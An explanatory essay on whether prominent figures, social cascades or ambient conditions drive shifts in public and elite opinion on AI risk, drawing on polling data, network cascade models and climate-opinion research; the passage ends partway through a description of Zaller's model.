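# How much a few prominent voices shape public and elite opinion on AI risk

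## The question and how opinion on AI risk is measured

Public opinion on AI risk is what ordinary people believe and feel about the harm that artificial intelligence could do, from lost jobs to human extinction. Elite opinion is the same beliefs and feelings among people with direct power or expertise: legislators, officials, executives, AI researchers and leading commentators. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mostly from North America and Europe. They found that sentiment was mixed but leaned somewhat toward concern, and argued that public attitudes will help determine the direction of AI policy.

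When opinion of either kind moves, there are three rival accounts of the cause.

One explanation for shifts in opinion on AI risk is the influence of prominent voices, meaning people whose statements about AI reach a national audience through the news, such as the head of an AI laboratory, a famous scientist or a president. If they cause a shift, it should appear within days or weeks of their statements. It should be larger when coverage is heavier and the audience trusts the speaker, and largest among people who heard the message. It should also fade after the speaker stops making the point, unless others keep repeating it.

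A cascade doesn't need a famous person to start it. One person changes their mind, a few friends follow, and each of them brings along others. In the threshold model, the standard formal version, people adopt a view once a large enough share of their contacts hold it. The timing is hard to predict because months can pass with no visible change before a fast rise. The size of a cascade depends much more on how people are connected and how ready they are to change their minds than on who started it, so a casual remark might set off a large shift even if a presidential speech set off none. The new view should spread in patches, through particular workplaces, congregations and group chats.

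The last account is that opinion responds to ambient conditions, which many people encounter without hearing from any particular speaker, such as using a chatbot, losing a job, paying more for electricity or seeing reports of an AI incident. If so, opinion should follow these conditions whether or not anyone gives speeches about them. The shift should be largest where exposure is greatest, cross party lines if exposure does, and last about as long as the conditions do.

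Nothing stops all three from working at once, so the practical question is how much of a given shift each one explains.

### Opinion leaders, famous people and party leaders

The term "opinion leader" has a narrower meaning in social science than in everyday speech. It comes from research on the 1940 US presidential campaign by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues. Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on fieldwork in Decatur, Illinois, in the mid-1940s (Gitlin, *Media Sociology*), made the term famous. In the book's "two-step flow" model, media messages reach most of the public through opinion leaders, meaning well-connected people who follow the news and pass it on.

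Elihu Katz's *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* (2015) describes two ways the researchers identified these people. They asked respondents whether they saw themselves as influential. They also found people who had changed their minds, asked them who had played a part, and interviewed both them and their supposed influencers. The opinion leaders paid more attention to the media than the people they had influenced did, and they came from every social class.

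An opinion leader on AI, in this sense, is the colleague who keeps up with the subject and whom others ask about it, and who might sway four people. Network researchers use a stronger term, "influential", for someone who directly influences far more people than average through personal ties.

Famous people influence opinion differently, because their followers know them but they don't know their followers. Katz's example is Kate Smith, a radio singer who urged Americans to buy war bonds during the Second World War, when millions treated her as a guide and mother figure. Party leaders can also influence opinion by sending a party cue, a signal of which side of an issue their supporters belong on. A cue can sway people who never weigh the argument.

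The two-step flow makes it harder to test whether prominent voices shape opinion on AI risk. If a warning about AI reaches most people secondhand, through conversation, a poll three days later may miss most of the effect. It is also harder to tell who influenced them. Katz reports Gitlin's objection that an opinion leader who merely relays the news is camouflage for the power of the media.

Van den Ban later concluded from a study of how Dutch farmers took up new methods that mass media and personal contact influence both leaders and followers. Katz warns that friends may appear to influence each other when they don't, because people sometimes drop contacts who disagree with them and take up with others who already think as they do. If friends share a view of AI, the reason may be how they chose each other. Katz eventually came to think that it is better to start by mapping who talks to whom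 about what than by looking for leaders.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Suppose that 40% of people are worried about AI in June and 46% in September, and that the head of a laboratory gave a widely reported warning in August. The effect of the warning is the difference between 46% and the counterfactual, which is what the September figure would have been if that person had stayed silent. Nobody can poll the counterfactual. If worry had been rising by 2 points a month since the winter, the best guess for the counterfactual is also 46%, which puts the estimated effect of the warning at zero rather than the full 6 points.

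The harder problem is that leaders speak when conditions change, not at random. A serious AI incident in July can frighten the public and also prompt the August warning, in which case the warning and the shift in opinion have a common cause. Public opinion can also influence leaders, as when a politician notices that voters are worried about AI and starts talking about it.

Evidence from other issues suggests that this is normal. Behr and Iyengar (1985) compared real-world conditions, television coverage and public concern over time for energy, inflation and unemployment. Coverage raised concern, and lead stories raised it much more than ordinary ones, but concern did not affect coverage. Real-world conditions affected concern both directly and by changing how much coverage an issue got. Someone who looked only at coverage would have attributed to the news some of the concern that prices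 and layoffs had caused.

The classic attempt to separate the influence of different speakers is Page, Shapiro and Dempsey's *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987). They collected 80 pairs of identically worded poll questions about US policy, asked about three months apart on average, and coded the television news from before and between the two polls. They assigned each story's source to one of ten categories, including the president, the opposing party, experts, news commentators, and events with no identifiable human actor. They estimated how well each category predicted the change in opinion.

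Commentators and experts both had very strong positive effects on opinion. Popular presidents tended to move opinion toward their positions, while unpopular ones did not. These results support the prominent-voice account, but opinion was mostly stable. The earlier poll alone accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the later one, and the average change was about 5 percentage points. Page and colleagues also conceded that commentators might be reflecting an existing consensus, which is the common-cause problem again.

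They also noticed that pollsters tend to ask about a subject when it is getting a lot of attention, so the first poll often finds high support. Support for the policy in question fell by 2.7 points on average by the second poll. A survey rushed out in the week of an alarming story about AI may likewise measure opinion at a peak.

### Belief, strength and salience

Opinion on AI risk includes whether a person thinks AI is likely to end humanity, how firmly they hold that view, and where they rank the issue among those that matter to them (its salience). These can change separately.

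The gap between believing in AI risk and treating it as a top issue can be very large. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The 25% of voters who held that belief without ranking AI in their top two made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

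One reading is that the belief is shallow. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested instead that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Jain compared this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the US Supreme Court decision protecting abortion rights. Overturning it had always been unpopular, but polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the court did it. If the same is true of AI, a speaker or an event could change politics a great deal without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

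Open-ended questions also suggest that AI risk has low salience. In 2024 the research organization Rethink Priorities cited a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory that asked people to name threats in their own words. About 7% of US respondents included AI.

Strength is harder to measure because most polls use rough verbal categories. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a small survey in which around 570 Americans instead estimated the chance that very advanced AI causes humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. The average answer was 24% and the median 11%. Half the respondents therefore put the risk at 11% or less. They would probably not call extinction "likely", though most people would find an 11% chance of it alarming. The estimates also varied with the answer format. Respondents gave substantially lower figures when they chose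 from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because seeing very small chances among the options made such answers seem reasonable.

### What wording does to the answer

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults a similar question from October 23 to 27, seven months before The Argument's 27% result. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point in the future, with 20% saying "very" likely and 34% "somewhat" likely (the parts do not add up to 53% because of rounding).

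Fear of extinction almost certainly did not halve over the winter. One poll sampled registered voters and the other all adults, but that is unlikely to account for a 26-point difference. The format of the October question probably matters more. It had no "not sure" option, so everyone had to choose a side. On the previous question, about AI's overall effect on humanity, 13% had chosen "not sure". Extinction also came last in a grid of five predictions, and a majority called each of them likely.

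Some of those predictions are hard to reconcile. In the same grid, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% expected AI to advance beyond human control. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have said "likely" to both. Someone could believe both, but a simpler explanation is that many people had no settled view and leaned toward "likely" for each item. Pew Research Center (1996) observed, about a different controversy, that when the public's thinking is unclear, very small differences in method can produce large differences in results.

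Asking about concern changes the answer again, because people can worry about something without thinking it will probably happen. In February and March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, while a Politico poll on the odds of extinction, reported by Talking Points Memo, produced a figure of 63%. Because the questions differed, June's 27% and September's 73% do not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

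Researchers can draw a conclusion when they ask comparable samples the same question before and after an event. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides such a comparison over a long span. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Question wording is unlikely to explain that gap, but with three years between the readings, many other things could.

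### How large a change has to be

Two polls with identical wording will still differ by chance because each reaches a different sample of people. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the standard error (roughly, how far a poll's figure typically falls from the true share) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a share near 50%, that is 1.58 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of error, about 3.1 points. The true share falls within that margin of the poll's figure in 95 polls out of 100.

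The margin for a change is larger, a point that Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, spelled out because polls almost never report it. Both polls carry their own error, and the squares of the errors add:

√(1.58² + 1.58²) = 2.24, and 1.96 × 2.24 = 4.4 points.

If opinion had not moved at all, two polls of 1,000 people would still differ by 4.4 points or more about one time in twenty. A smaller difference might be real, but those two polls cannot establish it. The same formula gives other thresholds:

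| People in each poll | Share holding the view | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | near 50% | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | near 27% | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | near 6% | 2.1 points |
| 3,000 | near 50% | 2.5 points |
| 330 (one party's supporters, say) | near 50% | 7.6 points |

These figures are minimums because pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that weighting widens the margin. A purely random sample of 1,770 would have a margin of 2.3 points, but the Yahoo/YouGov survey of that size reported 3.1, making it about as precise as a random sample of 1,000. If weighting widened the margins of two polls of 1,000 by the same proportion, their results would have to differ by 5.8 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

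The average change that Page and colleagues measured over about three months was 5 points, which is about the smallest shift a pair of standard polls can detect. A speech that moved national opinion by 2 points would be a remarkable feat for one person, but confirming the change would take two random samples of about 4,800 people each. Pew Research Center advises trusting a run of polls over any single pair, since a steady climb can be convincing even when each step is within the margin of error. For AI, Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) identifies two recurring YouGov surveys, on job automation and on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, as among the few that allow comparison over time. YouGov updates them twice a year, and so many people can comment on AI in six months that it is hard to attribute a change to any one of them.

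## A simulation that tested the power of influential people

In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), the sociologist Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds used computer simulations to test what they called the influentials hypothesis, the idea that a small minority who sway unusually many of their peers play a critical part in forming public opinion. In a simulation, researchers can have one member of an artificial population change their mind, record how far the change spreads, and then run it again with someone else going first. Polls can't show what would have happened if someone else had gone first.

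Plenty of research on the two-step flow had shown that some people sway those around them, but nobody had specified how swaying four friends adds up to a change in national opinion.

### How the model works

The rule for changing minds comes from a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (Watts and Dodds, 2009) explains the model using a crowd on the edge of a riot. Nobody in the crowd is sure whether rioting is a good idea, so each person watches the others and joins in only when enough of them have. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins.

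Suppose a crowd has 100 people. One will riot alone, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third needs two, and so on up to the last person, who needs 99. When the first person throws a stone, everybody ends up rioting. But if the person who needs one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, nobody follows the first person. The instigator is the same in both crowds, and a poll would find almost no difference between them.

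Granovetter's rioters watch everyone. Watts and Dodds gave each person a limited set of contacts instead, and stated the threshold as a share of them. Person *i* adopts the new view when

*b*ᵢ ≥ *φ*ᵢ,

where *b*ᵢ is the share of *i*'s contacts who already hold the view and *φ*ᵢ is *i*'s threshold. For their main results they used a threshold of 0.18, and they tried many other values. There is some evidence that people do behave like this. Watts and Dodds cite an experiment in which people trying to anticipate the majority choice in a group of 24 followed a threshold rule, although the threshold there was one half.

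The population had 10,000 people, each of whom influenced some number of others picked at random. That number covers only the people someone would sway on the issue at hand, so a person with 300 friends might influence three of them about AI. The numbers followed a Poisson distribution, so they stayed fairly close to the average. If the average is three, fewer than one person in 200 influences more than eight others.

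Watts and Dodds defined an influential as anyone in the top 10% by influence. Researchers had never agreed on a definition. Older studies counted people who swayed more than three or four peers, and one market research firm set the threshold as high as 14. But Watts and Dodds found that changing the cutoff made little difference to their conclusions.

Each run started with a single convert. If this pushed any of the convert's contacts over their thresholds, those contacts converted too, and could then convert contacts of their own. The run ended when nobody else would change. Watts and Dodds called a cascade "global" if it reached more than 1,000 of the 10,000 people. They compared the average cascade started by an influential with the average one started by an ordinary person.

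### What happened when influentials went first

Whether a large cascade could happen depended mainly on how many contacts people had. With too few, people were easy to convert, but the cascade soon had no one left to reach. With too many, a single convert was too small a share of anyone's contacts to change their mind. Large cascades occurred only in between, in a range Watts calls the cascade window, where influentials and ordinary people were both likely to start one.

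Influentials started larger cascades than ordinary people, but usually not much larger. When people had three contacts on average, an influential directly swayed about six, twice the usual number, but started cascades barely larger than average. Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* reported that someone with three times the usual connections almost always spread an idea substantially less than three times as far. The exception was a narrow band near the upper edge of the window, where an influential's advantage in cascade size was greater than their advantage in contacts.

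Watts and Dodds also tested whether influentials carry a cascade through its early stages. In sparse networks, where people averaged 1.5 contacts, early converts had more contacts than the typical person. In dense networks, where people averaged 5.75, they had fewer. In both, early converts averaged fewer contacts than the most connected 10% of people. Under a threshold rule, people with many contacts are hard to convert because each convert is only a small share of those contacts. Watts and Dodds concluded that large shifts come from "easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people".

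### Why two extra contacts can stop a cascade

Working through the arithmetic in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) makes the cascade window easier to believe.

If the threshold stays at 0.18, one convert is enough to persuade someone with five contacts (20% of them) but not someone with six (16.7%). One convert can therefore persuade only people with five contacts or fewer, whom Watts calls "vulnerable". Early in a cascade, the converts are so scattered that hardly anybody knows two of them, and the view can spread only through vulnerable people.

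Let *p*ₖ be the share of people with *k* contacts and *z* the average number of contacts. Now follow a link from a convert to one of their contacts. Popular people sit at the end of more links, so the chance of arriving at someone with *k* contacts is *kp*ₖ/*z*. If that person has five contacts or fewer, they convert and expose their *k* − 1 other contacts to the view. If they have six or more, they stay put and expose nobody. The average number of new people exposed through each contact is therefore

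*R* = Σ (*kp*ₖ/*z*)(*k* − 1), summed from *k* = 1 to 5.

A large cascade can happen only if *R* exceeds 1, just as an epidemic can happen only if each case causes more than one other. Watts writes the same condition as Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*p*ₖ > *z*, where the sum covers only vulnerable people.

In a Poisson network *p*ₖ = *e*⁻ᶻ*z*ᵏ/*k*!. The factor *k*(*k* − 1) cancels the top two terms of *k*!, leaving (*k* − 2)! underneath, and as *k* runs from 2 to 5, *k* − 2 runs from 0 to 3. What remains is

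*R* = *z* × P(Poisson(*z*) ≤ 3).

With four contacts on average, the probability is 0.433 and *R* is 4 × 0.433 = 1.73, so a single starter can set off a large cascade. With six, the probability drops to 0.151 and *R* to 0.91, so no single starter can, however well-connected. More contacts give each convert more people to tell, but they also make each of those people harder to persuade.

| Average number of contacts | People whom one convert can persuade | *R* | Can one person start a large cascade? |
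|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 0.98 | No |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 | Yes |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 | Yes |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 | Yes |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 | Yes |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 | No |

In the last row, the view surprisingly fails to spread, even though nearly half the population would still change their minds after meeting a single convert. This is because the people who are easy to persuade have few contacts and are seldom linked to each other.

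The formula strictly applies only to an infinitely large network, where the edges of the window are at about 1.02 and 5.77 contacts. When Watts simulated networks of 1,000 people, the edges were at 1.05 and 6.14. He ran 1,000 trials near the upper edge, and exactly one starter set off a cascade, which reached practically the entire population. Nothing about that starter would have identified it in advance. If opinion on AI risk is near such an edge, a long run of failed warnings is poor evidence that the next one will fail.

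Watts also worked out when a starter's connections matter. If *S* is the share of people in the largest connected cluster of vulnerable people, a starter with *k* contacts sets off a large cascade with probability

1 − (1 − *S*)ᵏ.

When people average four contacts, *S* is about 0.65. A starter with four contacts succeeds 98.5% of the time and one with eight 99.98% of the time, so doubling the contacts makes almost no difference. When people average 5.7 contacts, the population is only just ready to change, and *S* falls to about 0.04. A starter with six contacts then succeeds about 21% of the time and one with twelve about 37%. Being well connected helps mainly in populations like this second one.

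### Giving influentials every advantage

An obvious objection is that the influentials in the basic model had too little influence. People had three contacts on average, and the best-connected person swayed only 12 others. Watts and Dodds therefore built populations with the same average but a far more unequal spread of contacts, in which the best-connected person swayed 119. They called such people hyperinfluentials.

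At the lower edge of the cascade window, influentials in the unequal populations started cascades more than ten times as large as average while directly swaying only about six times as many people. But cascades were generally less successful in these populations, and even those that hyperinfluentials started did worse on average than the ones ordinary people started in the more equal populations. When a few people hold most of the connections, easily persuaded people have fewer connections through which to pass a view along. Watts and Dodds also doubted that hyperinfluentials exist, since they knew of no study in which one person had directly swayed more than 100 others.

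A person's friends also tend to know each other, a pattern missing from random networks. When Watts and Dodds sorted people into overlapping groups, cascades could occur under a wider range of conditions, but the influentials' advantage shrank. In some tight-knit populations, they started smaller cascades than average people did. They tended to belong to groups full of other influentials, who were hard to persuade.

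The last variant dropped thresholds. It used a contagion model from epidemiology, in which each encounter with a convert has the same independent chance of persuading someone, so people with many contacts become easier to persuade rather than harder. Cascades no longer had an upper limit on network density, and they became more frequent as networks got denser. Influentials' advantage in starting cascades was still never proportional to their number of contacts, this time because ordinary people were so successful at starting them. Hyperinfluentials did matter in the sparser of these networks, where they were among the first to convert and helped the view spread.

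Watts and Dodds compare social change to forest fires, since nobody explains a huge fire by the quality of the spark. "If it had been raining," Dodds told Science News, "that same match wouldn't have had an effect." They also warn that after any striking social change, someone can find the people who "started it" and credit the result to their special qualities, even if a thousand similar people had tried and failed. This mistake is very easy to make in histories of how the public came to fear AI.

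The simulations don't prove that real opinion works the same way. Nobody had measured a real influence network in enough detail to check the models against it, and Watts and Dodds said their models were neither realistic nor exhaustive. But they showed that the influentials hypothesis fails under most of the assumptions they tried, so anyone who relies on it has to state their own assumptions.

### What Twitter data show

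Twitter gave researchers something close to a real influence network, since it records who follows whom and who posts what first. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, including Watts, 2011) tracked 74 million postings of web links by 1.6 million users over two months in 2009. For each posting, the study counted the followers who reposted the link, then their own followers who reposted it, and so on.

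Usually nobody passed a link on. The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the original poster, and the median contained one. Bakshy and colleagues then used data from each person's first month to predict their second. Follower numbers and past success both improved the predictions, and the largest cascades tended to come from people who had plenty of each, which supports the case for influentials. But predictions about which particular user or link would spread widely were, in their words, "relatively unreliable". They advised marketers to target many people, and found that under a wide range of assumptions about cost, "ordinary influencers" with average reach or less were the best value.

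Reposting is a narrow measure of influence, as Bakshy and colleagues acknowledged. Someone can repost a link without it changing their politics, and people sometimes share a warning about AI to make fun of it. People who follow each other also have similar interests and might have posted the same link anyway.

A post can become popular in two ways. In a broadcast, one source reaches many people directly. In person-to-person spread, each person passes the post to a few others over many generations, as with a virus. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) distinguish the two by drawing the tree of who got the post from whom and averaging the number of steps between every pair of people in it. If one account posts a story and 100 followers repost it, the average is just under 2. If the same 101 people pass it along in a chain, each to the next,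 the average is 34.

They applied this to about a billion postings of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. They needed that many because only about one item in a thousand became even moderately popular, and closer to one in a million became a big hit. The hits varied, and some had spread over many generations. But the average number of steps was typically low, and it was no higher for the biggest items than for smaller ones. An item's popularity depended mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast.

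This is the best evidence in the network literature for the power of prominent voices, at least to get a message seen. Goel and colleagues also point out that advertising and mass media can produce a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, though people often take that curve as the sign of a cascade. The shape of a trend in worry about AI therefore cannot settle which of them caused it.

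Centola (2019), in *Influential Networks*, describes news stories that began with accounts of more than 100,000 followers. The stories reached those accounts' own followers well, but their spread fell off steeply among the followers' followers, where it depended on ordinary people with ordinary reach.

### Beliefs that need more than one source

News, such as a soccer score, spreads easily because people need to hear it only once. Centola and the sociologist Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that many other things spread only when people encounter them from two or more separate sources. They called these complex contagions and gave four reasons for the difference. Some actions are worthwhile only if others join in. A surprising claim is more credible when different people make it. An odd opinion or an unfamiliar cause seems more legitimate once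 several friends have adopted it. Excitement also builds in groups.

If each hearing of a message has an independent 5% chance of persuading someone, 20 hearings will persuade them with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if all 20 come from the same person. In a complex contagion, however, the number of separate sources matters, so 20 hearings from the same person count as one source and may have no effect.

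A person can learn from one source that the head of an AI laboratory fears human extinction, but probably needs to hear from several before sharing that fear or voting on it. This would help explain why so few of the voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat AI as a top issue, though there are other possible explanations.

If Centola and Macy are right, the best-connected people may not be the best ones to start with when spreading an unfamiliar belief. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) tested this in *The Influence "Paradox"*, using data from a trial that promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water in Honduran villages. In nine villages for each product, the trial's organizers had started with the 5% of people whom their neighbors named most often as friends or family. Chlorine did worse in villages where social ties were concentrated on a few people, but multivitamins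 showed no such pattern. Uptake was around 55% for chlorine and 61% to 74% for multivitamins, so Hsiao and Christakis think chlorine needed more social reinforcement. Nine villages is a small sample, and low uptake could have other causes.

Their simulations gave a similar result. In a network of 100 people with an average of seven contacts and a threshold of 15%, they converted the ten best-connected people at the start. Everybody adopted the behavior when ties were random, but only a little over half did when ties were concentrated on a few hubs. Hsiao and Christakis also reviewed earlier field trials, in which starting with popular people sometimes worked well and sometimes did no better than picking names at random, so the evidence on real communities is more divided than the 2007 simulation suggests. *Study Finds Surprising Source of Social Influence*, from the Annenberg School for Communication,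 reports that for ideas that challenge what people already believe, Centola and Douglas Guilbeault recommend starting instead with a close-knit cluster at the edge of the network.

### A laboratory head is a broadcaster

These findings are hard to apply to the head of an AI laboratory, because Watts and Dodds studied people who influence others through personal ties. They left out columnists, celebrities and anyone else who works through the media, and said that whether Oprah Winfrey sways public opinion is a separate question. Borge-Holthoefer, Baños and colleagues (2013), in *Cascading Behaviour in Complex Socio-Technical Networks*, also distinguish contagion, which passes locally from contact to contact, from the influence of a common source such as the mass media.

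The most extreme hyperinfluential in the simulation could reach 119 people out of 10,000, or about 1%, whereas the head of an AI laboratory who is on every front page can reach a large part of the country in a day. That kind of reach is different from having a lot of friends, so citing Watts and Dodds to show that famous people don't shape opinion on AI misuses their work.

The threshold rule gives a broadcaster an advantage that no single starter has. Watts derived the cascade condition for starting groups of no more than about a thousandth of the population. A broadcast can convert many more people at once, so someone with many contacts may have several converts among them. For example, a person with ten contacts might change their mind only once two of them have converted. The chance that at least two have converted is about 1 in 22,000 if 0.1% of the population has converted at random,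 and about 1 in 60 if 2% has.

Suppose people in a population average ten contacts and have a threshold of 0.18, well outside the window in which one person can start a large cascade. If a broadcast converts only a handful of people, they bring along about one more person for every three of them, on average, and the spread stops there. If it converts slightly more than 1.2% of the population at once, almost everybody eventually follows. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because they assume that everyone has the same low threshold, that the first converts are spread evenly, and that nobody changes back. But they show how a front-page story could start a large cascade in a population where no single person could.

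A broadcaster also changes what everybody else's connections are worth. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, simulated a population of 1,000 in which, at each step, a person's chance of adopting something new was

*α* + *β* × (share of their contacts who had already adopted it).

Here *β* is the strength of word of mouth, and *α* is the strength of advertising, news and anything else that reaches people from outside the network. With *α* at zero, a new idea reached half the population more than twice as fast when it started with the most central person as when it started with a random one. Most of that advantage disappeared when Rossman and Fisher raised *α* to 0.26% of its maximum, and almost all of it was gone above 3%. The maximum is a level strong enough to reach everyone within 100 steps in half the runs. The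 same happened in networks built from real data, including the emails of the energy company Enron and a set of Twitter exchanges with more than 500,000 users.

Even weak advertising has this effect because it creates new starting points all over the network, after which it hardly matters who was first. The model is limited because everybody in it eventually adopts the idea, so a starter can only affect the speed. Still, AI gets far more than a trace of news coverage, so it should matter a great deal whether newspapers and broadcasters carry a warning about AI, and little which well-connected engineer or pastor takes it up first. A laboratory head's influence would then depend less on personal qualities than on access to coverage, and another speaker with the same access and credibility might do about as well. Rossman and Fisher see their result as a return to the original two-step flow, with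 many minor opinion leaders rather than a few hubs.

The network models also apply to a person with that kind of access. A broadcast converts some people directly, and how many depends on the speaker, the coverage and the audience's trust. Those people then convert others, in numbers that depend on the population and that the speaker has little control over. The same warning from the same person could therefore have almost no effect one year and a large effect the next, after job losses or an AI incident have lowered people's thresholds. Fame alone would be a poor guide to which statements move opinion, and researchers would learn more by comparing one speaker's effect on different occasions than by comparing famous speakers with obscure ones.

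Repeated warnings from the same person should also have diminishing returns. If people need to hear a frightening claim from several sources before they accept it, a laboratory head who gives ten interviews still counts as one source, and one that many listeners see as having a commercial interest. A first warning from someone in a different group, such as a union leader, a general or a relative, should count for more than the eleventh interview.

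## Climate change as a precedent

Climate change is probably the best precedent for AI risk. In both cases, scientists warn of a danger that ordinary people can't check for themselves, and much of the harm lies in the future. Pollsters have also asked Americans about climate change for decades, and worry has varied enough for researchers to study why it changes. According to State of the Planet's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010. The scientific case didn't weaken in those years, so something else must have caused the fall.

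### How Brulle and colleagues measured concern

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) compared several possible causes of changes in public concern. The three sociologists first needed a consistent measure of that concern, because pollsters ask about climate change at irregular intervals and in different words.

Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate change* (2012) reports that the researchers combined 14 questions from 74 surveys, with 84,086 respondents in all, into an index with one figure for each quarter from 2002 to 2010. They used a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares each question only with other results for the same question. Suppose the share calling climate change a serious problem falls from 70% to 63%, and the share worrying a great deal falls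 from 40% to 36%. Each share has fallen by a tenth of its earlier level, so the index falls by about a tenth.

The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005. It climbed from early 2006 to a peak of about 53 in the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose again in the spring of 2009, around the time the House of Representatives voted on a climate bill, then fell and stayed low through 2010. The figures roughly match the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat.

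For *"Exciting" Public Opinion Study Debunks Claim Al Gore Polarized the Climate Debate*, the climate blogger Joe Romm asked the Stanford pollster Jon Krosnick about the index. Krosnick's own surveys showed the same peak in 2007, then a fall from 84% to 75% by 2009. But he was unsure what the index measured, since it mixed questions about personal risk, national risk and whether the news exaggerates. He also warned that its small changes were not statistically significant, so the rise in the spring of 2009 may be noise.

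### What moved the index

The researchers then looked for factors that rose and fell with concern. Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013) lists their measures, and Romm quotes many of the results.

| Possible cause | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Statements by Democrats and Republicans in Congress, votes on climate bills, number of hearings | Democratic statements raised concern and Republican votes against climate bills lowered it; these were the two strongest effects |
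| News coverage | Stories on network evening news, in *The New York Times*, and in three news magazines | More coverage went with more concern |
| Campaigning | Stories in environmental and conservative magazines, *New York Times* mentions of Al Gore's film | Mentions of the film raised concern |
| Economy and war | Unemployment, GDP, oil price, US war deaths | Unemployment and war deaths lowered concern; growth raised it |
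| Scientific information | Articles in *Science* and in popular science magazines, major assessment reports | A major report added 2.5 points, though the evidence was weak; each popular article added 0.2; articles in *Science* had no effect |
| Weather | Extreme heat, heavy rain, drought | No effect on national opinion |

Together these factors accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the index. News coverage alone accounted for almost half, but much of it was about what politicians were saying. Jenkins concluded that "the politics overwhelms the science".

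This is good evidence for the prominent-voice account, although the voices were mostly party leaders and there were a lot of them. The ambient conditions that mattered were the economy and the wars, which competed with climate change for attention. The weather result is more surprising, because a flood or a heat wave seems likely to change someone's mind. It may do so locally. State of the Planet mentions that people in the UK who had been through flooding became more concerned, and Brulle and colleagues allowed for the same effect in the United States, but there were too few such people to move a national poll.

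The ranking is only a rough guide because nine years give just 36 quarterly readings, very few for separating the effects of more than a dozen measures, and several of the measures changed together. In 2006 and 2007, Gore's film was in the news, senior Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills, and unemployment was low. All three conditions reversed or faded at about the same time.

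Brulle and colleagues' confidence in the role of party leaders also depends on a defensible choice of statistical model. People who were worried last quarter are likely to be worried this quarter, so the researchers tried adding the previous quarter's index to their calculations. Every other factor then lost statistical significance. They left the earlier index out of their main results, citing research showing that including it can wrongly suppress the effects of causes that also follow a trend.

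### Whether leaders act through the news

Politicians may influence public concern partly through news coverage. A later analysis by members of the same team extended the series to 52 quarters, from 2001 through 2013, and estimated separately how party leaders affected coverage, how coverage affected the public, and how leaders affected the public by other routes. Coverage raised concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on party leaders and the economy. Counting stories therefore overstates the effect of the news, because it includes some of the influence of the people in the stories.

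The longer series also reversed one of the earlier results. Weather now had an effect, perhaps because the four added years included the 2012 drought and Hurricane Sandy. The earlier result is therefore a weak basis for predicting that AI incidents won't change national opinion. The researchers cautioned that 52 quarters were too few for firm conclusions about cause.

None of this shows whether people heard the message from a politician on television or from a friend who had watched. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* (Santoro, Assaf and colleagues, 2021) tested both routes with 358 members of 30 student organizations. The experiment used space policy because few students had firm views on it. Each student read randomly assigned arguments for either government or private investment in space, and could see the survey answers of three friends in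 the same organization. After ten rounds, students had moved toward the arguments they had read themselves, but the study found no evidence that the arguments given to their friends affected their views.

That is evidence against a cascade, at least over a single session in which friends could see each other's answers but not argue about them. Most students barely changed their minds, so there was little change to spread between friends.

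### Why leaders' agreement matters

The standard explanation for these patterns comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's model, people first have to receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics. They then accept or reject it. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Finally, when a pollster calls, they don't look up a stored opinion. They answer from whatever considerations come to mind. If someone can recall *W* worrying considerations and *R* reassuring ones, the chance of a worried answer is

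*W* / (*W* + *R*).

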